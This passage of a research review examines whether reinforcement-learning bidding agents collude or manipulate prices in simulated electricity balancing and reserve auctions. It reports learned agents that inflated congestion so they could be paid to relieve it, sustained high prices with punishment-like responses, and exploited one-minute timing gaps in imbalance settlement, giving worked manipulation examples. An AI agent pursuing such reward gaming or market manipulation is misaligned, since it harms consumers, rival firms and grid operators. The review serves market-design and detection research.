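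Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. After a small forced price cut, both agents lowered their prices below that level before raising them again. A system merely drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to do this. Punishments were also harsher in configurations with higher profits. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the reactions as meaningless, but it does not show that they would deter a competitor able to plan several steps ahead.

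Other experiments show that high prices do not require punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) discusses work by John Asker and colleagues, whose agents estimated after each round what every possible price would have earned, not just the one they charged. Their prices usually fell to the competitive level, which suggests that the high prices of ordinary Q-learning are due in large part to the prices it leaves untested. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) describes how sellers that repeatedly fit a flawed model of demand, then choose the best price under that model, can end up above the competitive level without any threats.

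The disagreement matters for bringing prices down. If each agent has learned a strategy of punishment, it will take that strategy into any market. If the high price instead depends on a particular pair of agents, a new entrant or a retrained competitor can lower it, at least until the agents adapt to each other again.

### Results with deep-learning agents

Most learned agents for batteries and wind farms use neural networks, so results from Q-tables may not carry over to them. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared Q-tables with two deep-learning methods, the deep Q-network and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts a strategy directly in small steps. The table shows approximate profit gains for pairs of identical agents.

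| Simulated market | Q-table | Deep Q-network | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers differ in which product they prefer | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| The cheapest seller gets all the demand | 50% | 30% | 0% |
| As above, with limited capacity | 50% | 30% | 34% |

Deng and colleagues suggest that deep Q-networks price lower because they train on random samples of past experience, which breaks up the long runs of similar prices in which a Q-table can settle on a high one. Competition between different algorithms also tended to lower prices. But the deep-learning agents did worst for buyers in the version with limited capacity, the one closest to electricity. Even that version differs from a power auction, because the more expensive seller sells nothing even when the cheaper one has run out. A grid operator would have to buy the remaining power from the more expensive seller.

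Other deep-learning experiments found the opposite. Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues (2024), in *By Fair Means or Foul*, used the same two methods with three and five sellers. Prices settled above the competitive level, even when each agent could see only its own price. Deng and colleagues found that hiding rivals' prices brought Q-table agents close to the competitive price if they had short memories. Hiding information may therefore help much more against some algorithms than others. Schlechtinger and colleagues counted any price above the competitive benchmark as collusive, so their result does not show whether punishment contributed to the high prices.

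Frick did test for punishment, using soft actor-critic, the method behind the wind-farm agents described earlier. The average profit gain over 100 runs was about 30%, well below that of the Q-tables, but the agents needed only about 50,000 periods. In 36% of tests, the rival's response made a one-period price cut unprofitable. In most of the others, the cut gained very little, typically hundredths of a percent. With three agents, profits were somewhat lower and fewer tests showed effective punishment. Frick also tried PPO, which reached profit gains above 80% within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever the rival did. Deng and colleagues had found that PPO priced competitively under the same kind of demand. The choice of algorithm alone is therefore a poor predictor of pricing, since details of the set-up can reverse the result.

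Faster learning makes the risk more realistic in markets with frequent auctions. Fifty thousand auctions would take about 17 months if held every quarter-hour, but 137 years if held daily. Firms would more likely train their agents in simulation first. The rematching results suggest that separately trained agents would not coordinate at first, although they might learn to if they kept adapting in the live market. Most of this research assumes stable demand and a fixed set of competitors, which makes coordination easier to learn.

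### Four generators on a small grid

These pricing models leave out features of electricity markets such as transmission limits and a central auction. In *Algorithms in Power Markets*, Abada and Lambin simulated a few competing companies that each ran a fleet of household batteries. The simple Q-learning agents saw only past market prices but regularly reached outcomes that looked collusive. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, a later paper by Abada and Lambin attributes such outcomes to poor exploration, so the early result does not establish their cause.

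In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to separate collusion from other causes of high prices. They simulated four generators of 35 to 42 MW on a grid with seven locations, each with its own price. In each round, the generators submitted offers, and the operator chose the cheapest combination that met demand without overloading a line.

Each agent chose a single number β, the slope of its offer curve. The curve started at the generator's true cost and rose as it offered more of its capacity. With a cost of €20 per MWh and a β of 40, the first of 12 equal blocks was offered at about €22 per MWh and the last at about €58. An agent could withhold power by choosing a steeper slope. Each agent received data on its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not on its rivals' offers or profits.

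The researchers built 18 market settings by combining three features:

- **Grid:** with or without transmission limits
- **Demand:** 66, 85 or 96 MW in total
- **Cost differences:** none, medium (€10 to €30 per MWh) or large (€1 to €40 per MWh)

In each setting, the agents trained for 100,000 market clearings using a multi-agent version of TD3, an actor-critic method, with a discount factor of 0.99. The researchers studied the last 10,000 clearings, after random exploration had ended.

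Without transmission limits, prices rose only modestly above the level that true-cost bids would have produced. Total capacity was 157 MW, so any three of the four generators could have met even the highest demand. With limits, some generators became hard to replace, and prices rose much further. Prices were highest when demand was high and costs were similar.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou then chose three of the settings with transmission limits for closer study. They looked for cases where prices were fairly stable, agents were not simply bidding at the maximum, and at least one could have earned more in the short run by changing its offer. They applied three tests:

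- **Punishment:** They made one generator maximise its immediate profit in every round and checked whether the others lowered their offers, hurt its profit and later returned to their old behaviour.
- **Short-sightedness:** They retrained the agents with a very low discount factor and little memory. Collusion depends on both patience and memory, so prices should fall.
- **Successive best responses:** Starting from the learned offers, they let each generator in turn switch to its most profitable offer. Under collusion, the first to switch should gain at first and end up worse off as the others follow.

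| Setting | Punishment | Short-sightedness | Best responses | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, large cost differences | Yes | Punishment disappeared | Early gain, then loss | Consistent with collusion |
| Low demand, medium cost differences | Yes, by two of three rivals | Punishment disappeared | Early gain, then loss | Consistent with collusion |
| Medium demand, large cost differences | No | No punishment to remove | No such pattern | Market power |

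In the setting with low demand and medium cost differences, one generator barely reacted to the deviation. The researchers suggest that it could leave the punishment to the other two, whose response was enough to make the deviation unprofitable. In the medium-demand setting, none of the other generators reacted, and the deviating generator kept its gain.

The short-sightedness test gives weaker support than the table suggests. Prices were expected to fall when the agents lost their patience and memory, but offers did not fall consistently in any of the three settings. The researchers counted the test as supportive because the punishment disappeared. Some of that change was inevitable, since an agent that remembers almost nothing can hardly respond to what a rival did earlier. They acknowledge that market power also kept prices high in both low-demand settings. The agents there could bid high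 without punishment, though it may have contributed to the high prices.

The researchers did not force a generator to make a cheaper offer and then, for comparison, a more expensive one, and they did not pair agents from separate training runs. Their results therefore cannot rule out Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's explanation that agents return to their usual behaviour after any disturbance.

The market was also highly simplified. Demand, costs and the grid stayed fixed within each setting, so the agents could learn one stable pattern, whereas the need for balancing energy in a real market changes from minute to minute. During training, the software that evaluated each agent's actions could use information about the whole market, which rival firms would not normally share. This may have made coordination easier to learn, although the agents acted only on their own information afterwards.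 Limiting each agent to one number ruled out more complicated strategies. The researchers think this made collusion harder for the agents to find, but it also left the agents with less to coordinate.

Finally, the researchers tested only the settings they considered most suspicious, so two positive results out of three do not show how often collusion would appear across all 18 settings, let alone in real markets. The study does show that agents with limited information can develop a punishment-like response in a simulated power auction. This finding may not hold for reserve auctions, which have different rules and more variable demand.

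### Why a high price alone cannot prove collusion

In the earlier example of a 100 MW shortage, the operator needed both 60 MW bids. The provider that asked €180 per MWh could have asked €1,000 and still sold 40 MW, unless a price limit or a bid from abroad stopped it. Under marginal pricing, the other provider would also have received €1,000 without changing its bid. This is market power, which does not depend on the two providers meeting repeatedly but can produce the same price as collusion.

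A battery may also bid high because it is saving energy for a more profitable hour, which makes sense even in a perfectly competitive market. An investigator who compared its bid only with the cost of charging would wrongly conclude that the price was inflated. The pricing experiments also show that agents can set prices too high simply because they have learned badly. Each cause calls for a different response, and competition law mainly targets explicit agreements.

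Bids that move together do not prove coordination. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, studied large batteries in Australia from April 2025 to February 2026. Many owners leave bidding to software from outside providers. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, ran two thirds of the battery capacity whose provider he could identify. Batteries that used the same provider tended to change their bids together. This would happen even if the software chose each owner's bids independently, because the same forecast of a shortage would raise them all.

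Eschenbaum therefore tested whether the batteries passed up profits that an independent owner would have taken. Suppose a battery could earn $500 more by offering unused capacity at the market price, but the extra supply would lower the price and cost a rival's battery $600. An independent owner would make the offer, but software that gave equal weight to both batteries' profits would not. He looked for such cases by recalculating the Australian market's results with changed bids, allowing for the value of saving energy for later.

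During evening peaks, the batteries bid as if they gave nearly full weight to the profits of other firms' batteries with the same provider. This happened only when that provider controlled roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity close to setting the price. Eschenbaum found no sign of it below 30%, and above 70% there were too few separate owners to test. He also formed 500 comparison groups of batteries with different providers, and none explained the bids as well. He estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year.

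This evidence comes from a live market, but it concerns competitors that share software, not separate agents that learned to collude. The test uses bids and prices, so it cannot show whether the behaviour came from learning, deliberate design or some other feature of the software. Eschenbaum found the effect in the energy market but no sign of it in the markets for frequency control, the closest Australian equivalent to European reserves.

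## What agents learn to bid in simulated balancing and reserve auctions

In the four-generator study, demand never changed and the training software could use information about the whole market. Larger simulations are closer to real auctions because demand varies, generators have schedules to keep, and each agent learns only from its own profit. Their results differ widely. Agents lowered their bids towards cost in one simulated balancing market but bid several times their cost in another. The number of sellers explains part of the difference, but the auction rules and the range of prices the agents could choose from also matter.

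### Sixty-six generators on a British test grid

*PowerMarketJax* (Pan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) simulates five power markets and trains agents in each. Three of the markets use a simplified model of the British transmission grid with 66 nuclear, coal and gas units, each run by its own agent. A year of British demand data provides 329 days for training and 36 for evaluation.

The grid is British, but the market rules are closer to American ones. A day-ahead auction sets the schedule, and a real-time auction every half-hour settles only the differences from it. In the reserve market, the operator buys energy and reserve capacity together.

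In all three markets, each agent chose a markup between 1 and 2 and multiplied its true cost by it to get its energy bid. In the reserve market, it also set prices for two products, one that had to respond within 10 minutes and one within 30. The researchers tested two learning algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic, each in one version where all the agents shared a neural network and another where each agent had its own. No agent saw its rivals' bids or costs.

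The researchers also measured the incentives directly, by raising the bids of one generator at a time and then of all 66 together.

| Auction | Result of training | One generator raises its bid | All raise their bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead energy | Bids near 1.5 times cost | No gain beyond the learned level | Total profit keeps rising up to 2 times cost |
| Real-time balancing | Bids at 1.04 to 1.40 times cost | At 2 times cost, 27 of 30 units lose profit | Total profit hardly changes |
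| Reserve | £0.56–3.69 million a day more than cost-based bids | Gain of at most £0.08 million a day | Gain of £9.05 million a day at £150/MWh |

### How each auction rewards a higher bid

In the day-ahead auction, the clearing price applies to everything a generator sells. A unit with a cost of £40 per MWh that sells 500 MW at £50 makes a profit of £5,000 an hour. If a higher bid lifts the price to £60 and the unit still sells 400 MW, its profit rises to £8,000 an hour. With the two PPO learners, average prices on the evaluation days were 1.50 and 1.56 times what cost-based bids would have produced. Production costs changed by less than 1%, so almost all the extra revenue was profit.

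The generators would have earned even more in total if they had all bid twice their costs, but once the others were bidding about 1.5 times cost, no single unit gained by going higher. For example, the 14 nuclear units are all among the 16 cheapest, and demand almost always exceeds what those 16 can supply, so a more expensive plant almost always sets the price. A nuclear unit that raises its bid alone therefore leaves the price unchanged, and its agent gets no signal that a general increase would raise profits.

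The figure of 1.5 needs some caution because it is also the midpoint of the permitted range, roughly where untrained agents start. On a second test grid, where the limit was 1.4, average markups ended at 1.19 and 1.21, again close to the midpoint. Training still had an effect there, as units that set the price learned to bid closer to cost because any unit that alone kept its bids high lost sales to its rivals.

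The real-time auction gives the same £40 unit a different incentive, because the unit has already sold its 500 MW at the day-ahead price. Suppose it bids £60 and the operator replaces 100 MW of its output with power from a rival at £50. The unit must buy back that energy at £50 per MWh but saves only £40 in fuel, so it loses £500 over the half-hour. If it keeps its output, a higher real-time price applies only to the difference from its schedule. These differences were small, with a median gap between half-hourly demand and the schedule of 214 MW for the whole grid, less than 1% of average demand.

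For 19 of the 30 units scheduled to run, bidding at cost was the most profitable choice when the other units did the same. The largest loss a unit could make by raising its bid alone was about 35 times the largest gain. Average markups therefore fell during training. They started between 1.48 and 1.61 and ended at 1.04 for PPO with a shared network, 1.24 for PPO with separate networks and about 1.40 for both versions of soft actor-critic.

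The remaining markups were mostly left over from the start of training, because the other 36 units never ran and their bids could not affect their profit. With separate networks, their markups barely moved, for example from 1.48 to 1.49 under PPO. With a shared PPO network, they fell from 1.52 to 1.03, because the network was learning from the units that did run. An agent with its own network learns how to bid only if its bids change its results. A firm that deployed an agent without checking this could submit essentially arbitrary prices.

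In the model's reserve market, the only cost of keeping capacity available is the energy sales it displaces, so the cost-based reserve bid is zero. The operator needs a fixed amount of each reserve product, equal to 5% of forecast demand. When one generator raised its reserve bid to £150 per MWh, the operator could usually rely on others, and the median change in that generator's profit was zero. When all 66 generators raised their bids to that level, the operator had no cheaper source, and almost the entire price increase became profit.

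The learners' extra profit was at most about 40% of this joint gain, and training did not produce it. Untrained agents with random reserve bids already earned £2 million to £4.5 million a day more than they would have with cost-based bidding. PPO with a shared network lost most of that advantage during training, and the other three learners stayed close to their starting point.

This result does not show that reserve auctions are safe from tacit collusion. The agents could see their own previous output, their schedule, the day-ahead price, current demand and the reserve requirement, but no past real-time or reserve prices, so they could hardly have noticed a rival undercutting them, let alone punished it. The £9.05 million shows how much agents, or the firms behind them, could gain if they found a way to coordinate.

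### Agents that created demand for their own service

In another of the five markets, the buyer is a distribution system operator, which runs the local lower-voltage lines that supply homes and businesses. When a line is about to be overloaded, the system operator can pay battery operators to charge less or to discharge. Pan and colleagues modelled such a market on a Swiss network with 24 or 34 aggregators, which are firms that manage equipment for its owners. Each aggregator had one battery. Every hour, each agent announced how much it planned to charge and offered to change that plan for a price. The system operator paid the asking price for each accepted offer, with a floor of about CHF 150 per MWh.

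The operator bought this flexibility whenever the planned flow on a critical line, which included the batteries' charging, exceeded 98% of the line's rating. Suppose the line is rated at 10 MW and customers need 9.7 MW. This is below the 9.8 MW threshold, so the operator buys nothing. If the batteries behind the line announce 0.5 MW of charging, the planned flow rises to 10.2 MW and the operator must buy 0.4 MW. The agents can deliver it by cancelling 0.4 MW of the charging they announced. At the floor price, they earn about CHF 60 for the hour, although the line would have needed no relief without the batteries' charging.

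The agents learned to exploit this rule from the profit signal alone. With 24 batteries, when the aggregators bid at cost and planned no charging, the operator bought flexibility in 5.0% of hours, compared with 18.7% with soft actor-critic agents that shared a network. With 34 batteries, the figure rose from 4.9% to 15.4%. The operator also bought more often with the other three learners.

The researchers then added a monitor that excluded the agents' extra charging from the calculation of what the operator needed. In six paired runs with 34 batteries, daily purchases fell from about 3.2 MWh to 0.15 MWh, and each agent's daily return fell from about CHF 118 to CHF 1. Nearly all of the agents' income had therefore come from congestion they had caused. A real operator may find it harder to identify the added charging than the monitor did in the simulation, because a battery owner may have good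 reasons to charge at that hour.

Prices alone would not have revealed the problem. Accepted offers stayed within 1% of the floor in all the PPO runs and in three quarters of the soft actor-critic runs. When the researchers raised one agent's offer to 0.25% above the floor, the operator bought from its cheaper neighbours first, and the agent's sales over 36 days fell from 8.86 to 2.53 MWh. Raising the offer further, even to CHF 9,900 per MWh, did not reduce its sales any more, because in some hours the operator could not do without its battery.

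That agent would have earned more at prices above about 3.2 times the floor than at the floor itself. The learners did not reach those prices because they adjust in small steps, and a small increase from the floor reduced profit. An agent that started at a high price or explored more widely might have found them.

In the fifth market, 1,200 Belgian households with solar panels and batteries traded with their neighbours. A single household that charged its battery at midday and discharged it in the evening gained €1.13 a day. As more households followed the same schedule, midday prices rose and evening prices fell, until the gain became a loss when 210 to 240 households were following it.

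### Balancing auctions with three or six sellers

Most European balancing markets have far fewer than 66 independent sellers. Poplavskaya, Lago and de Vries (2020), in *Effect of market design on strategic bidding behavior*, modelled an aFRR market with three or six providers, using Austrian data. Each provider owned four generators with costs between about €10 and €75 per MWh, and could offer each generator at any of 50 prices, from its cost to ten times its cost. The agents trained for one simulated year with fitted Q-iteration, which estimates Q-values from a record of past bids and profits. The researchers then measured prices over a second year.

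The study tested two changes in EU market design. Under the older design, providers set their energy prices in the capacity auction, here a day ahead. Under the newer one, they submit them in a separate auction close to delivery, here every hour. The researchers also compared marginal pricing with pay-as-bid pricing, in which each provider receives the price it asked. When all three providers bid at cost, the average price of upward energy was €39 per MWh under every design. With three learning agents, the average prices were much higher:

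| Energy auction | Pay-as-bid | Marginal pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Joint with the daily capacity auction | €294 | €269 |
| Separate, every hour | €269 | €178 |

Both changes lowered prices, but the best combination still left them at more than four times the competitive level. Doubling the number of learning agents to six lowered prices only a little. Under pay-as-bid pricing, the average was €268 in the joint auction and €225 in the separate one. With a single learning agent among five that bid at cost, prices averaged €92 to €108, and the agent influenced them mainly when the operator needed every bidder.

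The agents usually offered their cheap generators near cost and their expensive ones at very high prices. The operator called on the expensive generators only 2% to 10% of the time, but those periods were very profitable. This pattern points to market power, but Poplavskaya and colleagues did not test for punishment, so it is unclear from the study whether tacit collusion also played a part. In a simplified trial, two agents with equal costs bid at cost when either could meet the whole demand. In another, two agents with costs of €50 came to bid an average of €240, which the researchers attribute to learning over repeated rounds.

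Simulated prices were lower in the hourly auction than in the daily one, although in theory frequent auctions make tacit collusion easier to sustain. One reason may be that an accepted high bid in the daily auction stayed in force for the whole delivery period. The two auctions differed in more than how often agents bid, so the result does not settle whether frequent bidding makes collusion easier.

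### Letting more providers bid for energy

*Making the most of short-term flexibility in the balancing market* (Poplavskaya, Lago and colleagues, 2021) extended the model to include free bids from providers without a capacity contract. Each learning agent now combined one algorithm for the capacity auction with another for the energy auction. The researchers trained the two algorithms in turn over several simulated years and rewarded both for the combined profit. The operator paid capacity providers the price they asked and energy providers the marginal price.

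When all three regular providers bid at cost, the operator's annual bill was €12.6 million for capacity and €6.0 million for energy. The table shows the bill in millions of euros when one or all three were learning agents.

| Who could bid for energy | One learner: capacity | One learner: energy | Three learners: capacity | Three learners: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winners of the capacity auction | 19.0 | 18.9 | 233.5 | 30.8 |
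| Winners and one outside provider | 19.3 | 2.2 | 343.0 | 15.6 |
| Winners, losers and one outside provider | 22.1 | 0.5 | 541.5 | 0.6 |

With one learning agent, the outside provider cut the average price of upward energy from €115 to €44.50 per MWh, even though only part of its 100 MW of wind and gas capacity was available in any given hour. But the researchers had programmed it to bid at cost, so the result shows what a competitive newcomer could achieve. A newcomer that learned to bid strategically might lower the price much less.

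Free bids also weakened the incentive to bid below cost in the capacity auction. When only winners of that auction could sell energy, the single learning agent made 16% of its upward capacity bids below cost to secure a place in the more profitable energy auction. That share fell to 1% when an outside provider competed for energy, and to 3% when losers of the capacity auction could also bid for energy.

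The very high capacity costs with three learning agents result mostly from how the model was set up. The agents could withhold part of their capacity, and the researchers had added a backup provider that filled any gap and always bid €300 per MW. In the case with one outside provider, upward capacity cost €294 on average, which suggests that the backup supplied nearly all of it. The researchers advise caution with these figures. The simulation supports the idea that strategic bidding can move from the energy auction to the capacity auction, but it doesn't reliably estimate the cost.

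Real firms have responded to a rule change in a similar way. In 2018, Germany began to consider energy prices as well as capacity prices when it selected reserve providers. Capacity prices jumped while energy prices fell, and prices returned to normal soon after Germany abandoned the method in mid-2019. These price changes reflect firms' bidding in general and don't show whether any of the firms used learned agents.

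### An early experiment with price caps

*Exploring market power using deep reinforcement learning for intelligent bidding strategies* (Kell, Forshaw and McGough, 2020) tested whether a price cap could limit market power. It simulated Britain's 2018 day-ahead market, with 60 companies and 1,085 power plants. A learning agent controlled one company or a group of companies, and the rest bid at cost.

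With a cap of £600 per MWh, average prices began to rise when the agent controlled around 11% of capacity, but stayed between £70 and £100 until its share reached about 35%. Above that, they jumped to between £170 and £220. With a cap of £150, about twice the average price in 2018, prices stayed between roughly £60 and £80 whatever the agent's share.

The experiment provides little evidence on whether separate agents would learn to collude, because Kell and colleagues treated each colluding group as a single agent. They also used the average market price as the reward instead of the company's own profit, which gives an agent a stronger incentive to raise prices than a firm that takes lost sales into account would have.

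### Why real bids may differ

Ownership explains some of the contrast between the British and Austrian models. On the British test grid, each of the 66 units maximised its own profit. A real company often owns several power stations, so it can accept lost sales at one if the higher price benefits the others. The Austrian agents had such portfolios. They also faced few competitors and sold all the balancing energy the operator needed, not just small adjustments to an earlier schedule.

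The limits researchers set on bids also shaped the results. Agents on the British grid could bid up to twice their cost, while those in the 2020 Austrian model could bid up to ten times their cost. In the Austrian joint auction, prices for upward energy regularly exceeded €700 per MWh, close to the €750 maximum for the most expensive generators. A higher limit might have produced higher prices. When the researchers instead let every generator bid up to €500, agents with cheap generators rarely won and learned poorly.

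Neither model includes much of what makes today's balancing markets suitable for learned agents. No agent in the British or Austrian auctions controlled a battery, and no firm practised implicit balancing. The Austrian models had no bids from abroad. The 2020 model also used only the net imbalance for each quarter-hour, so it missed the brief peaks that can drive prices up.

The agents also learned under unusual conditions. In each British simulation, every agent used the same algorithm with standard settings. In the real-time and reserve markets, the agents trained on about 614,000 half-hours, or 35 years, of trading. Real competitors would use different software, retrain it at different times and switch it off if it lost money. Pan and colleagues say their results do not predict how real firms would behave. Poplavskaya and colleagues note that several agents learning at once may never settle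 on a stable outcome.

The 2020 study found that its simulated prices resembled Austrian prices from 2017 and 2018, which also rose far above generation costs. This resemblance makes the simulated price levels plausible, but real firms could have reached similar prices for other reasons.

A real market with free bids can depart far from a model's favourable case, as Germany's did. In November 2020, Germany opened a separate balancing energy auction to bidders without capacity contracts. Prices rose to tens of thousands of euros per MWh, until the regulator capped them at €10,000. Poplavskaya and colleagues suggest that few newcomers had yet qualified and that existing firms were testing the limits of the new market. Germany had also kept pay-as-bid pricing and four-hour products, unlike the simulated design. In the researchers' model with three learning agents, where losers of the capacity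 auction could still bid for energy, the energy bill was €19.9 million a year without an outside provider and €0.6 million with one.

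## How an agent can move the imbalance price it is paid

A battery owner who practises implicit balancing makes no offer, but the battery's output still moves the price by changing how much reserve the operator needs. In an earlier example, discharging 50 MW into a shortage lowered the price paid to the owner from €180 to €90 per MWh. An owner with a fast battery can also gain from this effect by making the imbalance worse for one minute and collecting the more extreme price for the whole quarter-hour. Researchers have shown this only in simulation. In June 2019, however, traders exploited a different flaw in Germany's imbalance price, and the country ran almost 10 GW short.

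### One minute against fourteen

*Gaming Strategies in European Imbalance Settlement Mechanisms* (Karimi Madahi et al.) traces the problem to a mismatch in timing. The operator activates reserves every few seconds, and these activations determine the price, but each firm's deviation is settled on its total over 15 minutes. If a firm worsens the imbalance for one minute and reduces it for the other fourteen, its total still counts as helpful, and it receives the price produced by the minute in which it made the imbalance worse.

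Suppose an area is 55 MW short for a whole quarter-hour, and the operator again has one bid of 60 MW at €90 per MWh and another of 60 MW at €180. A battery that discharges at 10 MW throughout delivers 2.5 MWh. The cheaper bid covers the remaining 45 MW, so the price is €90 and the owner earns €225.

Now suppose the battery charges at 10 MW for one minute and discharges at 10 MW for the other fourteen. During that first minute the shortage grows to 65 MW, and the operator needs the second bid. The battery delivers only 2.17 MWh net, but under marginal pricing the second bid sets the price for the whole quarter-hour at €180 per MWh, so the owner earns €390. The table also shows the result if the second bid costs €1,000 per MWh.

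| Battery's behaviour | Revenue under marginal pricing | Revenue under volume-weighted pricing |
|---|---|---|
| Steady discharge | €225 | €225 |
| One minute of charging, second bid at €180 | €390 | €213 |
| One minute of charging, second bid at €1,000 | €2,167 | €379 |

Under volume-weighted pricing, the high-priced minute affects the average only in proportion to its share of the energy. If the second bid is €180, the average price rises to about €98, and the owner would have earned more by discharging steadily. The manoeuvre becomes worthwhile if the second bid is €1,000, which raises the average to €175. Averaging therefore gives less protection when the next bid on the list is much more expensive.

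Vermeulen (2025) reached a similar conclusion in the master's thesis *Balancing Markets: Imbalance Pricing Designs*, using optimisation models of the Belgian and Dutch markets. Marginal pricing left more room for gaming, while averaging reduced an asset's effect on the price but could not prevent extreme prices. The two studies are not fully independent, since Kenneth Bruninx supervised the thesis and co-wrote the paper on gaming strategies.

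### Four quarter-hours in Belgium and the Netherlands

Karimi Madahi and colleagues looked for such opportunities in real data from 2023. They modelled a 10 MW, 20 MWh battery with two linked optimisation problems. One set the battery's output for each minute to maximise its revenue. The other represented the operator, which activated the cheapest reserves that would cover the remaining imbalance. They solved the two together, so the battery's schedule reflected the operator's response.

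They also fixed the total energy the battery exchanged in each quarter-hour. Revenue is the imbalance price multiplied by that energy, so the optimiser could raise revenue only by changing the price. They compared its schedule with a steady one that exchanged the same energy. They gave the optimiser perfect foresight by supplying the system imbalance for every minute before it chose a schedule.

The paper illustrates two strategies for each country. In the table, prices are in euros per MWh, and the gain is the difference between the optimised and steady schedules.

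| Quarter-hour from | Average battery power | Price, steady | Price, optimised | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 25 March, 20:30 | 2.6 MW charging | −84.75 | −351.26 | €692.90 (recalculated: €173) |
| Belgium, 2 May, 10:00 | 8.9 MW charging | 136.90 | −87.80 | €499.90 |
| Netherlands, 17 January, 00:00 | 9 MW discharging | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Netherlands, 26 January, 17:00 | 5.7 MW charging | 133.50 | −255 | €550.39 |

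In one quarter-hour on 25 March, the Belgian area had an average surplus of 2.66 MW and the price was negative, so the operator, Elia, paid firms to take energy. The optimised battery charged in every minute except the seventh, when it discharged at its full 10 MW. To keep the same average, it must have charged at about 3.5 MW in the other minutes. Elia was already using more downward reserve in minute seven than at any other time in the quarter-hour, and the extra 10 MW made it accept bids with much lower prices.

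The reported gain of €692.90 appears to be about four times too high because of an arithmetic error. Charging at an average of 2.6 MW for a quarter of an hour takes 0.65 MWh, so with a price change of €266.51 per MWh, the gain should be about €173. The reported figure is about 2.6 × 266.51, which treats 2.6 MW as 2.6 MWh. The paper's other profit figures account for the quarter-hour, and the error does not affect the price change.

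Other firms could lose more than the battery's owner gained. A firm with 8 MWh of unplanned surplus would have paid €678 at the original price and €2,810 at the new one. The extra €2,132 is about twelve times the owner's gain.

In Belgium on 2 May, the surplus averaged 4.37 MW. Steady charging at 8.9 MW turned it into a shortage, the price became positive, and the battery lost €304.60. The optimised battery discharged in the first minute, which made the surplus large enough to trigger a manual reserve bid. That bid started in minute three and stayed active until the end of the quarter-hour. According to Karimi Madahi and colleagues, this let the battery charge heavily without reversing the system imbalance, and the battery earned €195.30.

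This explanation is hard to follow, because the battery takes the same average of 8.9 MW under both schedules, which turns a surplus of 4.37 MW into a shortage of about 4.5 MW. The favourable price must come from how the model treats the manual reserve, and it is unclear whether Elia's own calculation would have given the same result.

The Dutch case, on 17 January, depends on the country's regulation state. TenneT's series of upward minus downward activation rose throughout the quarter-hour, so the period counted as upward regulation and the highest upward price applied. The series can rise even while the area still has a surplus. The battery discharged for most of the period and worsened the imbalance in nearly every minute. In minute 14 it charged instead, which triggered more expensive upward bids. Its owner would have received a shortage price for energy delivered mostly during a surplus.

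In the Netherlands on 26 January, steady charging at 5.7 MW forced TenneT to activate upward reserve in several minutes when the surplus was close to zero. (The paper describes this as discharging, but the sign of the battery's power and the prices only fit charging.) Because TenneT had then activated reserves in both directions, dual pricing applied and the battery had to pay €133.50 per MWh. The optimised battery stayed idle in those minutes, which avoided dual pricing, and discharged in minute six so that TenneT would activate downward bids at extreme prices. Only the discharge is gaming. Staying idle avoided an overshoot, which is what dual pricing should encourage. The paper does not report how much of the €550 came from each step.

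The four cases show that the strategies are possible under the modelled rules, but not how often they would be profitable. Karimi Madahi and colleagues chose quarter-hours that illustrate each strategy and did not report an annual profit. They assumed that other traders would not react, and they calculated prices for each minute, although the real controllers work in four-second cycles.

The two Belgian examples would probably not work the same way today. In both, the system imbalance was well inside the deadband that Elia has applied since 2024, where the imbalance price formula now includes the spot price. The deadband does not cover larger imbalances, which Vermeulen found give an asset the most room to push prices to extremes.

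### Whether a learned agent would find these strategies

A real battery owner lacks perfect foresight, but the manoeuvre can be profitable without it. In the example above with marginal pricing and a second bid at €180, one minute of charging raises revenue from €225 to €390 if it triggers that bid. If it doesn't, the price stays at €90 and revenue falls to €195. The manoeuvre therefore raises average revenue if it succeeds more than about 15% of the time. Dutch traders can estimate their chances from the reserve data TenneT publishes.

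Whether an agent can learn this depends on the market it trains in. Bruninx and colleagues list 13 studies, including their own, that trained agents to control batteries, vehicles or other equipment during imbalance settlement:

- Nine ignore the agent's effect on the price.
- Two calculate the effect from a whole quarter-hour.
- Two calculate it minute by minute.

An agent cannot discover price manipulation if its actions never change the price during training. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning-based Energy Arbitrage Strategies in Imbalance Settlement Mechanism* (Karimi Madahi, Claessens and Develder, 2024) describes such an agent, which controls a 1 MW battery. The agent acts every minute and the operator settles its position at the 15-minute price, so the timing mismatch is present, but the agent's output does not affect that price in training. A simulator that uses only the average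 imbalance over 15 minutes also hides the opportunity for manipulation, because one bad minute looks the same as a slightly smaller contribution throughout.

The wind-farm agents of Bruninx and colleagues are one of the two exceptions, because their output changed the simulated price every minute. At the end of each quarter-hour, the agent receives a reward equal to the final price multiplied by the farm's total deviation. It observes the current minute, its accumulated deviation, the current marginal prices in both directions and a forecast of the system imbalance. In principle, this is enough for it to learn the strategy. During a surplus, a farm that has been curtailing could return to full output for a minute, push the price further below zero and then curtail again.

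The published results do not show whether the agents ever did this. Bruninx and colleagues counted only the overshoots described earlier, in which an agent moved the simulated price against its own farm. The more cautious agents avoided some overshoots by spending 11% to 15% less time curtailing. To test for gaming, researchers could compare an agent's minute-by-minute output with a steady schedule of the same total energy, as Karimi Madahi and colleagues did for the optimiser.

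The other exception is the earlier comparison of learned and optimised battery control, in which a 50 MW battery was large enough to influence which reserves Elia activated. Several small agents can move the price together. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using Monte Carlo Tree Search* simulated a cluster of separately trained battery agents that all reacted to the latest published price. Karimi Madahi and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that publishing data every minute can sometimes change the final price significantly.

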